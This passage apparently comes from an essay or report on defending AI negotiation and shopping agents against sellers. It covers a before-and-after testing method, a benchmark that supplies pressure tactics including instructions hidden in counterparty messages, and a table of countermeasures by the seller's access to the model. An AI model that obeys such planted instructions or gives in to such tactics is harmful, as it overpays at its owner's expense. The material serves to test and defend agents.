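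Allouah and colleagues' before-and-after method suits this kind of testing. With 200 runs before a change and 200 after, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is at most 5 percentage points. At 1.6 cents a probe, the 400 runs cost $6.40. That is a lot for one small purchase, but a developer could spread the cost over many customers.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* provides ready-made pressure tactics, including false deadlines, invented legal limits and instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages. Its counterparty also walks away from agents that keep making extreme proposals, so an agent can't do well just by refusing to concede.

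A good result shows only that this search failed. As with the defended Go programs, a newly trained attacker may still succeed, so an owner should repeat the test after each model update and with stronger searches. Allouah and colleagues suggest publishing each model's shopping biases on public dashboards, which would help owners choose an agent but would also show sellers which biases to exploit.

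### The measures by level of access

The table shows how each measure works against sellers with different access to the negotiator's model.

| Measure | Open weights | API access | Live conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit in code | Caps the price | Caps the price | Caps the price |
| Private prompt, fine-tuning or version | Makes copies less accurate, but the seller can test guesses freely | Makes copies less accurate, and each guess costs money | Makes it harder to use knowledge from other sales |
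| Monitoring API use | No effect | May catch large searches, but can easily miss eight probes | No effect |
| Several sellers | Caps the price near the rival's cost if the agent compares well | Same, but the seller pays for each test of its listing | Same, but the seller can tune its listing only from real sales |
| Sealed bids chosen by code | Leaves the buyer's maximum as the main target | Same | Same |
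| One posted price | Prevents tailoring, but copies can help set the price | Same | Prevents tailoring |
| Generic request from an intermediary | Hides much of the profile, but not the model's habits | Same | Hides much of the profile |
| Execution evidence | Proves which rule set the price, but not whether copies shaped it | Same | Proves which rule set the price |
| Testing one's own agent | Finds some weaknesses first, but the seller can search longer | Same, but a longer search costs the seller more | Finds weaknesses that a seller would struggle to find live |
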